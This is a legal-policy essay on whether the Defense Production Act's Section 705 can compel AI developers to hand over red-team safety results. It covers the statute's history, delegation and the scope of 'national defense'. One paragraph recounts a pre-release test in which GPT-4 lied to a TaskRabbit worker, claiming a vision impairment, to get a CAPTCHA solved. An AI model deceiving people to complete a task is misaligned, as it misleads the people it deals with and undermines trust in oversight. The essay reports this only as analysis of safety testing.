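# Can the Defense Production Act Compel AI Developers to Hand Over Red-Team Results?

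## The Defense Production Act and the demand for AI safety tests

The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) is a United States statute that lets the President direct and support private industry for the national defense. Presidents have mostly used it to get physical goods, such as bomber parts, ventilators and graphite. Section 705 of the act also lets the President require companies to hand over reports and records, and the government has long used it to study the industries that supply the national defense. In October 2023 President Joe Biden invoked the DPA to make developers of the largest artificial intelligence models tell the government what their safety tests had found.

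President Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and no court has ruled on whether the AI demand was lawful. Anyone drafting or receiving a new demand therefore has to rely on the statute, the government's past surveys of other industries, and cases about other subjects.

### A law for the Korean War

Congress modeled the DPA on the First and Second War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942, under which the executive branch ran much of American industry during the Second World War. *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023), a Congressional Research Service report, notes that the 1942 act let the government put its orders ahead of private ones and allocate materials. The same act let the President obtain the information, records and reports needed to enforce it. The government needed this power along with the power to give orders because officials could not ration a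 material such as steel without knowing who had it.

Much of this authority lapsed after 1945. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and on July 19 President Harry Truman asked Congress for the means to fight. Consumer prices rose and food shortages appeared while Congress debated, according to Bell's history for the US Army War College, *A Little-known Bill of Great National Significance*. Both chambers passed the DPA on September 1, and Truman signed it a week later.

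The original Act had seven titles, which together covered almost every part of the economy. The President could put defense orders first, requisition property, pay for new factories, fix wages and prices, intervene in labor disputes and restrict consumer and real estate credit. The seventh title contained the remaining provisions. Truman used these powers sparingly until China entered the war in late November. He then set up an Office of Defense Mobilization under Charles E. Wilson, the president of General Electric, who oversaw nineteen agencies.

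In 1953 Congress let four titles lapse: requisition, wages and prices, labor disputes, and credit. Titles I, III and VII remain. The House and Senate committees that handle banking and finance still have jurisdiction over the DPA because in 1950 it was as much about running the economy as about arming soldiers.

### The three titles still in use

Title I, which covers priorities and allocations, lets the government require a company to accept an order and fill it before anyone else's, and control who gets scarce materials. Most uses draw no notice. Neenan and Nicastro report that the Defense Department says it includes a priority rating in virtually every eligible contract as a standard clause. The conspicuous uses have come in emergencies. In April 2020, the Department of Health and Human Services used Title I for a $489.4 million contract with General Motors for 30,000 ventilators, an example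 Levin (2025) gave in testimony to a House subcommittee, *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*.

Title III lets the government offer loans, loan guarantees, purchase commitments and subsidies to companies that make goods needed for national defense. By Levin's count, Congress put about $952 million into the fund for this work in fiscal years 2010 to 2019 and at least $4.4 billion in 2020 to 2025. In a recent use that had little to do with weapons, Trump determined in October 2026 that petroleum production and refining were essential to national defense, which could open federal funding to oil projects, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*.

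Title VII contains the Act's general provisions. It defines terms, lets competing companies make defense agreements that antitrust law might otherwise forbid, and includes the sunset clause, under which most of the DPA expires unless Congress extends it. Title VII also includes Section 705, the information-gathering power, which President Barack Obama delegated to the Secretary of Commerce in 2012. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses this power to conduct industrial base surveys, which are mandatory questionnaires to companies. The "industrial base" means the firms and facilities able to supply what the national defense needs.

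Industry surveys are an ordinary part of BIS's work. According to a notice that Newsroom America carried in November 2026, the bureau and the Pentagon were to survey about 500 manufacturers to find out what holds back additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing, in defense supply. Such a survey clearly does not regulate 3D printers, and much of the argument about AI is over how closely a demand for red-team results resembles it.

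The DPA's titles grant separate powers, though people often speak of "invoking the DPA" as if it were one power. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act* (2026), thought that Hegseth probably meant Title I. Biden had relied on the information power in Title VII, and Rozenshtein called the move from that to Title I an enormous escalation. He added that Biden's order makes it harder for a company to argue that the DPA does not reach AI at all, but does not make every demand on an AI company lawful.

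Critics think the Act has already expanded too far beyond its Korean War origins. Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes a wartime mobilization law that has become a general-purpose tool of presidential intervention in the economy. Bell, who does not object to the law itself, would remove "emergency preparedness" from its definition of national defense, arguing that the wider scope has weakened the Act as a means of preparing for war. This dispute was already under way when the AI demand came. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) lists the demand among uses of the Act that include responses to California's energy crisis, Hurricane Maria and the baby formula shortage of 2022.

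### What a red-team test is

A red-team test is a structured attempt to find dangerous abilities or flaws in an AI system. The name comes from military exercises in which one side plays the enemy. Testers choose a hazard, such as help with a biological weapon, and give the model tasks related to it. They try to draw out the worst behavior they can by rewording requests, giving the model tools, or working around its refusals. They then record and score the results. The developer may change the model or add safeguards, and the testers then try again.

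Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, which tested whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself without human help. In one task, GPT-4 needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots, so it messaged a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Still, OpenAI reported in the system card, the safety document it published with the model, that the tested versions were ineffective at replicating on their own.

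As that example shows, "red-team results" can refer to different records. A government that received only the summary would learn that the model had failed at self-replication, but it would need the transcript to learn that the model had lied to a stranger to get a task done. OpenAI also disclosed that the testers never had the final version of the model, so even a complete file would have described a slightly different model from the one the public got. Anyone drafting a demand has to decide which records to ask for, and from which stage of development.

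### Which models the government had in mind

Biden aimed his order at "dual-use foundation models." A foundation model is a large, general system with many uses, and "dual-use" is an export-control term for technology with both civilian and military applications. The Federal Register's official text, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), requires the model to be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, in which a model learns from data without human labels. The model must also have at least tens of billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and be useful across a wide range of contexts.

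The last condition is the important one. The model must perform at a high level, or be easy to modify so that it does, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy or public health. The order gives three illustrations:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
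- evading human control through deception or obfuscation.

A model with safeguards against these uses still meets the definition. What counts is the ability underneath.

Whether a model is dangerous enough to meet the definition depends on how it performs, which the developer may not know until someone has tested it. Biden dealt with this problem by addressing *potential* dual-use models and temporarily treating the amount of computing power used in training as a proxy for danger. This made it easy to determine which models were covered, though computing power is at best a rough guide to what a model can do.

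### Why a government would want the results early

In January 2024, Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, gave the simplest reason for the demand when he said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). Knowing this before release matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters), because other people can then copy and alter the model, and the developer has no practical way to recall it. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can withdraw it, but perhaps only after someone has misused it.

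Early notice would also give officials time to prepare. If a model can find unknown flaws in the software that runs hospitals or power stations, the agencies that protect those systems would want to start repairs before attackers have the same tool. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes this point about a later, voluntary scheme, but adds that federal files containing sensitive model details and cyber-threat data would be a target for malicious actors.

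The results are also only as good as the tests. According to Boak, when the reporting duty began, companies had committed to a set of test categories but had no common standard. Two developers could test for the same hazard in different ways and submit results that nobody could compare. Early disclosure still seems valuable, at least for the gravest hazards, but a thin or badly designed test could falsely reassure officials.

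Buchanan gave a reason to regulate a product, but Congress wrote the DPA to secure supplies. Much of the legal difficulty comes from the difference between these aims.

### From the 2023 order to its revocation

The government first secured voluntary safety commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House in July 2023, according to Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data*. On October 30, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Secretary of Commerce to start requiring reports within 90 days.

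The order cited the DPA as a whole without naming a section. The Congressional Research Service's *The AI Executive Order and Its Potential Implications for DOD* (December 2023) stated that the order "most likely" rested on Title VII, and quoted a commentator who called the use of the DPA surprising. It also cited as a weakness that a later President can rescind an executive order.

On January 29, 2024, Boak reported that the administration was about to put the requirement into effect. Accounts often date the companies' first reports to early 2024, but the announcement is evidence only that the duty had begun, not that any particular company had filed. In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have made the demand a regular reporting duty. BIS had not issued a final version when Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025.

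The revocation ended the reporting demand but did not change the statute. Trump has since preferred voluntary cooperation, and an order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government 30 days with certain advanced models before other trusted partners receive them. In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill, late in 2026 to widen incident reporting and add some audit duties, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Such a law could make the DPA unnecessary for this purpose. Until one passes, a President who wanted mandatory reports would probably use Section 705 again.

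### Four questions to ask of any demand

A new demand could differ from Biden's, and small differences in drafting could change whether the Act can compel developers to comply. For any version, a reader has to settle four questions.

1. **Does the statute give the power?** Section 705 is broad, but it ties the information to carrying out the DPA. A court might also want clearer words from Congress before it accepted a major new role for the executive in AI.
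2. **Is the purpose national defense?** The statutory definition takes in energy, homeland security and critical infrastructure as well as the military. A study of AI systems that the Pentagon buys fits easily. A general inquiry into whether consumer chatbots are safe is a harder case.
3. **Does the demand stay within reporting?** A developer that has already tested its model for help with biological weapons can send in the file. One that has not would have to find experts, design a test and run it, and a power to obtain information may not stretch to that.
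4. **Is the power in force?** Congress has renewed the DPA more than fifty times, sometimes for short periods and sometimes after letting it lapse. A demand that was sound in one month could lack authority in the next, so the date on it needs checking against the latest extension.

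## What Section 705 lets the President demand

Whether the Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the President demand red-team results depends mostly on Section 705(a). It entitles the President to obtain information while the DPA is in effect and for two years afterward. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that this power covers studies of the industrial base, and the AI demand is based largely on that sentence. The rest of Section 705(a) sets two conditions and lets federal courts enforce subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or produce documents.

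### Whom the President may ask, and by what means

The President may seek information from "any person," which the Act defines to include individuals, corporations, partnerships and other organized groups. Levin notes that the definition also covers "any State or local government or agency thereof." It does not require the person to hold a defense contract. A demand for red-team results could therefore go to a developer that refuses all military work, the cloud company that hosts its models, or an outside group that ran the tests.

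Commerce has defended this breadth before. At a House hearing in March 2003, a member planned to offer an amendment barring DPA contracts with companies that had certain senior officials as employees or directors. Karan Bhatia, a deputy under secretary at the department, objected that the amendment also seemed to exempt those companies from the Act's reporting requirements. He said Commerce wanted responses from every company so that its studies would be complete and accurate (House Committee on Financial Services, *H.R. 1280—The Defense Production Act Reauthorization of 2003*, 2003). The same reasoning favors asking every large AI developer, not only those that already cooperate.

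The President may act "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise." A regulation suits a standing duty on a class of companies, such as quarterly reporting, while a subpoena suits a demand for particular documents from the person who holds them. "Otherwise" is a catch-all that easily covers a mandatory questionnaire.

### What the President may obtain

Section 705(a) lists several things the President may require. None of the words mentions software, but each has a plausible counterpart in AI testing.

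| Words in the statute | What they would plausibly reach |
|---|---|
| "information" | Answers to questions, such as which hazards a developer tested for and on which version of the model |
| "reports" | A written account of the results, from summary scores to a full narrative |
| "the keeping of such records" | An instruction to retain the prompts, transcripts and logs of future tests |
| inspection of "books, records, and other writings, premises or property" | A visit by officials to read the complete test files |
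| "sworn testimony" | Questions, under oath, to the people who ran the tests |

A developer might keep the scores from a test but delete the transcripts. A later demand for the transcripts would then produce nothing, so an instruction to keep them has to come before the test.

Inspection of "property" is harder to apply. A trained model is its developer's property, and an official might argue that inspecting it requires running it. But Congress chose these words in 1950 for factories and account books, and reading them as permission to experiment on a company's product would be bold. A drafter who only wants existing results doesn't need that reading.

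The President may obtain whatever information is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion." "Appropriate" requires less than "necessary," and the reference to discretion gives courts a reason to accept the President's judgment about how much detail officials need. On the most natural reading, however, the President has discretion only over which information to obtain, and that information must still serve one of the purposes Congress named.

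Congress may narrow what the President can demand. In April 2026, the House Financial Services Committee voted 41–0 to report a wide-ranging bill that would forbid using this power to obtain sensitive personally identifiable information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Red-team transcripts can contain such information because testers sometimes try to make a model reveal private details from its training data. If the bill became law, a demand for full transcripts would probably have to let developers redact that information.

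### Information for running the Act itself

The older of the two permitted purposes is "the enforcement or the administration" of the DPA and of regulations or orders issued under it. Enforcement includes checking whether a company gave a Title I order the required priority. Administration is a looser term that covers the decisions the Act leaves to the President.

Before the government may buy or subsidize an industrial resource under Section 303 of Title III, the President has to determine that American industry could not reasonably be expected to provide it in time without help, as Levin explains. Officials need facts about the industry to make that finding. If they were considering buying AI systems that defend power stations from hackers, they would have an obvious reason to ask whether testers had turned those systems against their operators. That reason would cover only the systems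 under consideration and would not justify collecting every developer's results on biological weapons.

Section 705 lets the President demand information needed to enforce "orders issued thereunder," but an order that relies only on Section 705 for its authority can't also supply the purpose that the section requires. Otherwise, the President could sign a DPA order telling developers to report their tests and then claim to need the reports to enforce that order, which is circular. Such an order has to serve some other function of the Act or support an industry study.

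### Why Congress added industry studies in 2003

The other permitted purpose is "industry studies assessing the capabilities of the United States industrial base" to support national defense. Commerce was already using Section 705 for such studies when it asked Congress for this language. In *Statement of Karan K. Bhatia*, Bhatia (2003) told the Senate banking committee that the department was confident its practice matched what Congress intended, but that making the intent explicit would help. At the time, Commerce was studying parachutes, batteries for munitions, shipbuilders' subcontractors, and textiles and clothing.

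Nobody presented the change as major. At the House hearing, subcommittee chairman Peter King described the bill's amendments as "mostly technical," and Bhatia called this one minor but important. The *Defense Production Act Reauthorization of 2003* put the new sentence under the heading "Clarification of Presidential Authority." The bill became law on December 19 with the wording Commerce had requested.

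This history helps the government in one respect. Congress knew and approved of Commerce sending compulsory questions to ordinary manufacturers in peacetime. Congress did not limit the studies to a list of industries, so the absence of AI from the 2003 discussion is not by itself a reason to exclude AI developers.

This background also helps developers. Bhatia described studies of whether American firms could supply what the military needed and how far they depended on foreign materials, but he did not describe a way to find out whether a product was dangerous to the public. It is hard to argue that Congress created a new system for supervising technology companies in a sentence that its sponsors regarded as a minor clarification. A court would begin with the words, which are broad, but this background would give it a reason to read them narrowly.

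Under the 2003 sentence, the President's authority "includes" obtaining information for industry studies, which suggests that Congress saw the studies as an example of administering the Act. A developer could therefore argue that a study must lead to some decision under the DPA, such as a Title III purchase. The wording gives this argument some support, but Commerce's practice counts against it. Bhatia testified that the armed services, Congress or industry usually requested the studies, and that they served as benchmarks of an industry's health. Congress endorsed this practice without asking for a closer connection to particular decisions.

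The word "capabilities" poses a more serious difficulty for an AI demand. The statute refers to the capabilities of the industrial base, whereas red-team results describe the capabilities of a model. The two sometimes overlap. For example, if an attacker can easily take control of a model that the military plans to use, that affects what the industry can supply. But a finding that a chatbot gives an amateur useful advice about growing a pathogen mainly concerns a hazard, and the government would have to explain how it bears on supply.

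In the same short 2003 law, Congress also ordered a report on offsets, which are side benefits, such as local production, that foreign governments demand when they buy American weapons. For that report, Commerce could require only information "available through the existing data collection and reporting systems" of a company. Congress placed no such limit on industry studies, which suggests that a company may have to compile figures it does not already keep in the form requested. The omission is much weaker evidence that a company has to conduct a new experiment.

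### How the power passes to Commerce

Section 705 names only the President, so a demand from anyone else needs a delegation. In 2003 Commerce traced its authority for industry studies to Section 705 and to Executive Order 12656, which dated from 1988. The current delegation is the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13603—National Defense Resources Preparedness* (2012), which revoked two paragraphs of the 1988 order. Three of its provisions matter here:

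- Section 104(d) tells the Secretary of Commerce to analyze the industrial base's capacity to support national defense, in cooperation with the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security and other agencies.
- Section 802(a) gives agency heads the President's Title VII powers, with some exceptions, for carrying out the work delegated to them.
- Section 802(b) lets them pass those powers down to other officials, which allows BIS to run the surveys.

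This arrangement was still in place in October 2026. President Trump amended the 2012 order in March of that year, but only to let the Secretary of Energy share a power over energy supplies (Executive Office of the President, *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act*, 2026).

Obama's order leaves some doubt about whether Commerce can issue subpoenas for industry studies. Section 802(b) specifically connects the Section 705 subpoena power to priorities and allocations, Title III programs, the offsets report and the Treasury's reviews of foreign investment, but it doesn't mention industry studies. Commerce could argue that the list only gives examples, because the order introduces it with "shall include," and that the general delegation in Section 802(a) covers subpoenas. But if the general delegation already covers them, the list seems unnecessary.

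A mandatory survey is therefore legally safer than a subpoena for a Commerce industry study. A President could remove the doubt about subpoenas by delegating the power to issue them in a new order.

The 2012 order also directs Commerce to recommend ways to make American industries more competitive internationally, a goal that does not appear in Section 705. Competitiveness can be part of a study of defense supply, but an executive order cannot expand the power that Congress granted. A demand meant only to help American AI companies outsell foreign rivals would have little support in the statute's text.

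### Defining scope and purpose before the demand

Section 705(a) requires the President to issue regulations ensuring that officials use the section's authority only after "competent authority" has defined the scope and purpose of the inquiry. An agency that sends its questions first and works out the reason when a company objects has not met this condition.

For subpoenas, the Obama administration implemented this requirement in the 2012 order itself, by assigning the definition to the responsible agency head or a designee. For surveys, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted a regulation in 2015, *U.S. Industrial Base Surveys Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950*. BIS may not send a survey under that regulation until it has established a scope and purpose consistent with its DPA authority.

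In an AI inquiry, the scope would identify the developers, models, hazards, types of records and dates. The purpose would be a question about the industrial base, such as "to determine whether commercial models can resist attack well enough for use in military logistics." "To make sure that AI is safe" would be inadequate because it states a public goal without connecting it to defense supply. A precise purpose also limits the demand, since a company can object to questions that do not fit it.

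The 2015 regulation covers only surveys for industry studies. Any other demand, such as an inquiry by a different department, would need its own regulation to satisfy Section 705(a). BIS's 2024 proposal would have created a standing duty for AI developers, but the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still lists only the six general sections on surveys.

### Whether another agency already has the data

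The remaining condition is that neither a federal agency nor any "other responsible agency" can already supply "adequate and authoritative data" on the subject. This protects companies from answering the same question twice. It also fits Commerce's rationale for its surveys, which Bhatia defended partly by saying that they produce detailed data unavailable elsewhere.

When Biden signed his order in October 2023, the condition was easy to meet because government agencies held few red-team results. By 2026 there were at least two sources to check. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of assessments that concern their internal use of such models. The federal Center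 for AI Standards and Innovation also tests some models under voluntary agreements with developers. The center and BIS are both part of the Commerce Department, so BIS could easily get the center's findings.

California's office could well count as an "other responsible agency," since Congress did not limit the phrase to federal bodies. The President could arguably even obtain its files, because the Act's definition of "person" includes state agencies. Reports that developers post on their own websites do not qualify, because a company is not an agency. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) words its regulation slightly differently, barring surveys that duplicate data already available to it from a federal "or other authoritative source," which might include a published company report. BIS could answer that a developer's summary of its own tests is not authoritative when the study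 is meant to check such summaries.

Much depends on what "adequate" means, and the government has the better case on that question. The summaries California receives are unlikely to contain the failed attempts, the prompts that worked or the scores for each task. The federal center's findings are probably more detailed, but they cover only the models developers chose to submit. A study of an industry needs comparable answers from all the main firms.

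The condition therefore seems unlikely to defeat a well-drafted demand in 2026, but it should narrow it. BIS would have trouble justifying a request for information that California or another part of the Commerce Department already held. It could justify asking for the underlying records, or for results from developers that had submitted nothing. As voluntary testing and state laws produce more information, BIS will have to do more to check what is already available before it sends a survey.

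### A checklist for the text

A drafter, or a company's lawyer, can compare a demand with Section 705(a) in this order:

1. **Recipient.** Confirm that the recipient is a "person" under the Act. Almost any developer, tester or cloud company will be.
2. **Sender.** Trace the power from the President to the official who signed the demand. If the document is a subpoena for an industry study, look for a delegation newer than the 2012 order.
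3. **Items.** Match each item to a word in the statute: information, reports, record-keeping, inspection or testimony. Mark any item that would require the company to do something else, such as design a test.
4. **End.** Identify the decision under the DPA that the information would support, or the question about the industrial base that it would help answer. If there is neither, better paperwork will not save the demand.
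5. **Scope and purpose.** Find the document that defines them, and check that a competent official approved it before the demand went out.
6. **Existing data.** Ask for the agency's list of what federal and state bodies already hold, with a reason why it falls short for each item.
7. **Regulation.** Check that a regulation applies these last two conditions to this type of demand. The 2015 rule does so for BIS surveys.

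## Deciding whether AI safety tests concern the "national defense"

An industry study under Section 705 has to assess how well American industry can "support the national defense." Congress defined that phrase in the DPA to cover much more than armies and weapons, and presidents have applied it to goods such as home insulation. But red-team tests differ from almost every past use because they usually look for dangers rather than shortages.

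### What the definition covers

Under Section 702(14) of the Act, national defense means "programs for military and energy production or construction," military or infrastructure aid to foreign nations, and "homeland security, stockpiling, space, and any directly related activity." It also includes certain emergency preparedness work and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration." A demand needs to fit only one item on this list.

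The first part of the definition of "national defense" covers making or building things for the armed forces, which can include software. Congress defined "materials" to include products and the technical information that goes with them, and "services" to include work needed to develop or use an industrial resource. Energy production also counts, whether or not the military uses the energy.

The Act separately defines homeland security, which "includes" efforts to prevent terrorist attacks within the United States, reduce the country's vulnerability to them, limit their damage, and recover from them. Because Congress wrote "includes," the list may be incomplete, but every item on it concerns terrorism, so an accident with an AI model would fit the definition poorly.

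The terms "stockpiling" and "space" cover little of what most AI developers do, though a model that helps run satellites could fall under "space." The definition also includes "any directly related activity," but the word "directly" keeps this from being a catch-all. Testing a model that the Army is about to buy is directly related to military production, but testing whether that model can write a persuasive advertisement is not, unless the Army wants to use it for something similar.

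Emergency preparedness counts as national defense only when officials carry it out under Title VI of the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law. Neenan and Nicastro quote that law's definition, which includes measures to prepare for a hazard, reduce its effects on civilians and repair vital utilities. In *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, Mehra (2025) points out that a hazard can be a natural disaster or an "accidental or man-caused event." The release of a pathogen would qualify as a hazard, but a general worry about disasters would not be enough, because the activity has to belong to a program under the Stafford Act.

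Critical infrastructure is the most useful part of the "national defense" definition for demanding AI test results. The term covers systems and assets, "whether physical or cyber-based," whose loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, which Congress expressly said includes economic security and public health. The threat need not involve war or terrorism, so a model that could shut down hospitals by mistake would be as relevant as one that an enemy could use to attack them.

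The definition of national defense begins with the word "programs," so its most natural reading covers work that the government carries out or supports, not everything that affects the country's safety. A drafter should therefore name a program, such as the Pentagon's purchase of language models for logistics or a federal effort to protect the power grid.

Under the 2012 executive order on DPA powers, which the U.S. Code reprints, an agency may use Title I for a program only after the Secretary of Defense, Energy or Homeland Security determines in writing that the program is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. This requirement does not apply to demands for information, but Commerce would be in a stronger position with such a finding from the Pentagon or Homeland Security than with only its own opinion.

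### How Congress widened the term

In 1950, according to Neenan and Nicastro, the definition covered the operations of the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and other departments substantially concerned with defense. The amendment notes in the U.S. Code trace most of what followed:

- In 1953 Congress added construction, military assistance to foreign nations and stockpiling.
- In 1970 it added space.
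- In 1992 it rewrote the Act's definitions.
- In 1994 it added emergency preparedness under the Stafford Act.
- In 2003 it added critical infrastructure protection and restoration.
- In 2009 it added homeland security and infrastructure assistance to foreign nations.

The date when energy was added to the definition is less clear. Mehra says 1980, but the official notes list no change to the definition that year. She may have been thinking of Section 106, a separate provision that designates energy as a strategic and critical material. Testimony from the Congressional Research Service (2025) quotes the definition's 1992 wording, which already included energy production.

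The 2003 change matters most for AI because Congress made it in the same law that authorized industry studies. A study of whether American companies can protect the power grid from attack is therefore well within what that Congress approved.

Mehra calls the 2009 amendments relatively minor, which seems an understatement. They added homeland security to the definition of "national defense", and that is the part that best fits an AI model that could help terrorists. Congress may expand the definition further, since a pending House bill would add public health emergencies. According to the Congressional Research Service, the same bill would create a subcommittee to study how emerging technologies, including artificial intelligence, affect activities essential to national defense. That is some sign that lawmakers consider AI relevant to the Act, but a bill that has not passed can't settle what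 the current definition means.

### How presidents have stretched it

Presidents were using the DPA for civilian energy by the 1970s. Mehra recounts that Gerald Ford used it to speed construction of the Trans-Alaska Pipeline and Jimmy Carter used it to fund research into synthetic fuels. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Donald Trump used it for ventilators and masks, and both he and Joe Biden used it to speed up vaccines. Mehra accepts vaccines as national defense because they had no substitute.

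She objects to Trump's designation of meat-processing plants as critical infrastructure, which he made to keep them open during the pandemic. She argues that trouble at those plants affected one part of a varied food industry, and that people could eat something else. The statute's requirement of a "debilitating impact" gives her some support. But a President who saw empty shelves in April 2020 might reasonably have judged the danger to be more serious.

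In 2022 Biden took the Act further from its military origins. The Washington Times (2022) reported that he issued two DPA authorizations in May to replenish infant formula, after a recall and a long factory closure. On June 6 he invoked the Act for clean energy, including solar panels, heat pumps and insulation. Reason's *The Defense Production Act Has Become a License for Central Planning* quotes the White House's claim that insulation is "essential to the national defense" and asks what product would not qualify.

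In the Defense Production Act's opening findings, Congress endorsed both renewable energy and "energy conservation measures" as ways to maintain the industrial base, so the case for treating them as national defense concerns is stronger than critics suggest. The findings offer no such support for infant formula. The closest fit in the Act's definition of national defense is emergency preparedness, but Mehra notes that many families could buy store-brand formula instead.

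Trump's determination of October 22, 2026, on petroleum is also easier to defend than the one on formula. "Energy production" plainly includes producing and refining oil. Reuters reported that the memo also covered pipelines and fuel storage, and that it listed constrained financing, slow permitting and supply-chain limits as causes of the shortfall. Fuel prices had surged since the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February. Someone who thinks the subsidies are unwise could still accept that they fall within the definition.

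Some members of Congress object to this development. An article in American Affairs quotes Representative Andy Barr's complaint that the Act has "drifted from its original focus on national defense," and argues that such complaints misunderstand the Act's origins and purposes. Barr describes the history fairly, but Congress caused much of the drift by amending the definition of "national defense."

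These precedents help the government less than they appear to. The R Street Institute's *What's the Defense Production Act and Why Do We Care?* describes the usual sequence, in which an administration identifies a production deficiency, declares it a matter of national defense and tries to speed up production. The practice predates the Act. Tucker (2024) told a House committee that Franklin Roosevelt used the Act's forerunners to raise aluminum output sevenfold. Presidents have expanded the list of goods that count as defense goods, but in each of these cases they wanted more of the good. The government would not be seeking more AI by demanding red-team results. The baby formula precedent would be closer if Biden had used the Act to find out whether formula was safe.

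### Two ways to read it for AI

The first argument for the broad reading is that the military is a customer for commercial AI. The Congressional Research Service's note on Biden's AI order quotes the 2022 National Defense Strategy, under which the Pentagon would be a "fast-follower" where commercial firms led in militarily useful AI. It also cites a 2023 Government Accountability Office audit, which found that many parts of the department were already acquiring, developing or using AI. If the Pentagon uses the same model as the public, any flaw in that model also affects a defense product. The note mentions that one analyst, Michael Klare, thought poor red-team results might deter the Pentagon from buying a model. In that case the results would directly affect defense supply.

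Infrastructure provides another argument for the broad reading. Power companies, hospitals and banks are part of American industry, and their ability to keep operating under attack is arguably one of the industrial base's capabilities. Congress supported this view in the Act's statement of policy, which provides that officials should use DPA authorities "to reduce the vulnerability of the United States to terrorist attacks." Statements of policy do not grant powers, but they help a court choose between two plausible meanings.

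Biden's order combined these arguments. It required reporting to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI," including for national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure. The wording was careful, since "availability" is a supply term and the adjectives made safety a quality of the AI supplied. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* objected that nobody had yet proven AI vital to national defense. That objection became harder to sustain by February 2026, when the Defense Secretary was threatening to use the DPA to get Anthropic's models on his own terms.

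On the narrow reading, the Act exists to ensure that the country can get what it needs in time. Mehra argues that Biden's reporting demand had no connection to boosting production, stockpiling or acquiring tangible goods. Congress's opening findings support her argument, since they refer to the industrial base's ability "to supply materials and services." The Act's main powers are also for obtaining goods, not taking them off the market, so it offers no obvious way to deal with a commercial chatbot that gives dangerous advice. Critics therefore suspect that the demand's real purpose was regulation.

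Two of Mehra's supporting points are weaker. The first is that the Act covers only tangible goods, but the definition contains no such limit, and Congress expressly included services and technical information elsewhere in the statute. The second is that the order addresses a speculative future threat, but preparedness always concerns events that have not happened yet, and Congress added preparedness to the definition in 1994.

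Her argument about supply is much harder to dismiss. Even when an AI hazard relates to something on the list, the government still has to connect that hazard to what industry can supply.

### Five kinds of result

Biden's order named the first three hazards in the table below. Developers also test for the other two.

| Red-team result | Limb that carries it best | Case on the broad reading | Where the link breaks on the narrow reading |
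|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Homeland security; emergency preparedness | Terrorists could use the model, so officials need to know what to prepare for | The result describes an attacker's options, not industry's ability to supply vaccines or anything else |
| Cyberattack ability | Critical infrastructure protection | The model could break into power or hospital systems | The study asks only how dangerous the model is, and not how well companies can defend those systems |
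| Self-replication | Critical infrastructure protection; military production if the armed forces use the model | A model that copies itself could spread through vital networks or leave a military one | No defense program uses the model, and the test shows no route from the developer's servers to a vital system |
| Persuasion | Homeland security, for terrorist recruitment | Extremists could use the model to find and win over recruits | Most persuasion concerns votes, purchases or opinions, which no limb covers |
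| Bias or inaccuracy | Military production, if the armed forces buy the model | Errors in translation or planning would make the product unfit for defense use | The flaw affects only civilian users, such as job applicants |

Results from cyberattack tests have the best claim to concern the "national defense", and they may qualify even under the narrow reading. Mehra herself thinks the ordinary meaning of national security probably now includes protecting power grids and communication networks from cyberattacks. The government also wants to use the same skills that make a model dangerous here. The Congressional Research Service notes that Biden's order required the Pentagon to run a pilot project using AI to find and fix flaws in national security software. A high score on a hacking test is therefore evidence of both a threat and a useful product, and the government would have an obvious reason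 to request it when studying whether American developers can supply good defensive tools.

Biological weapons are probably the gravest hazard in the table. The homeland security part of the definition easily covers the threat, but the connection to supply is harder to show. An agency could address this by studying a different industry. For example, Commerce could survey makers of vaccines, diagnostic tests and protective equipment to learn whether they could cope with an attack that AI had made easier. Red-team results would help it decide how severe an attack to plan for. The AI developers would then be supplying evidence for a study of another industry, which Section 705 arguably allows because the President may obtain information from any person. Commerce would need to know how much help a model gave, but it would have little use for a transcript containing the actual instructions.

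Tests for self-replication are harder to fit within "national defense" because the main fear is loss of control, and the Act's homeland security examples all involve terrorism. The government could avoid this problem by relying on the part of the definition that covers infrastructure, but it would still need evidence that the model threatens infrastructure. Copying a file within a test environment does not show that a model can reach a power station. If the Pentagon uses the model, the government can argue more simply that a buyer needs to know whether software will stay where it was installed.

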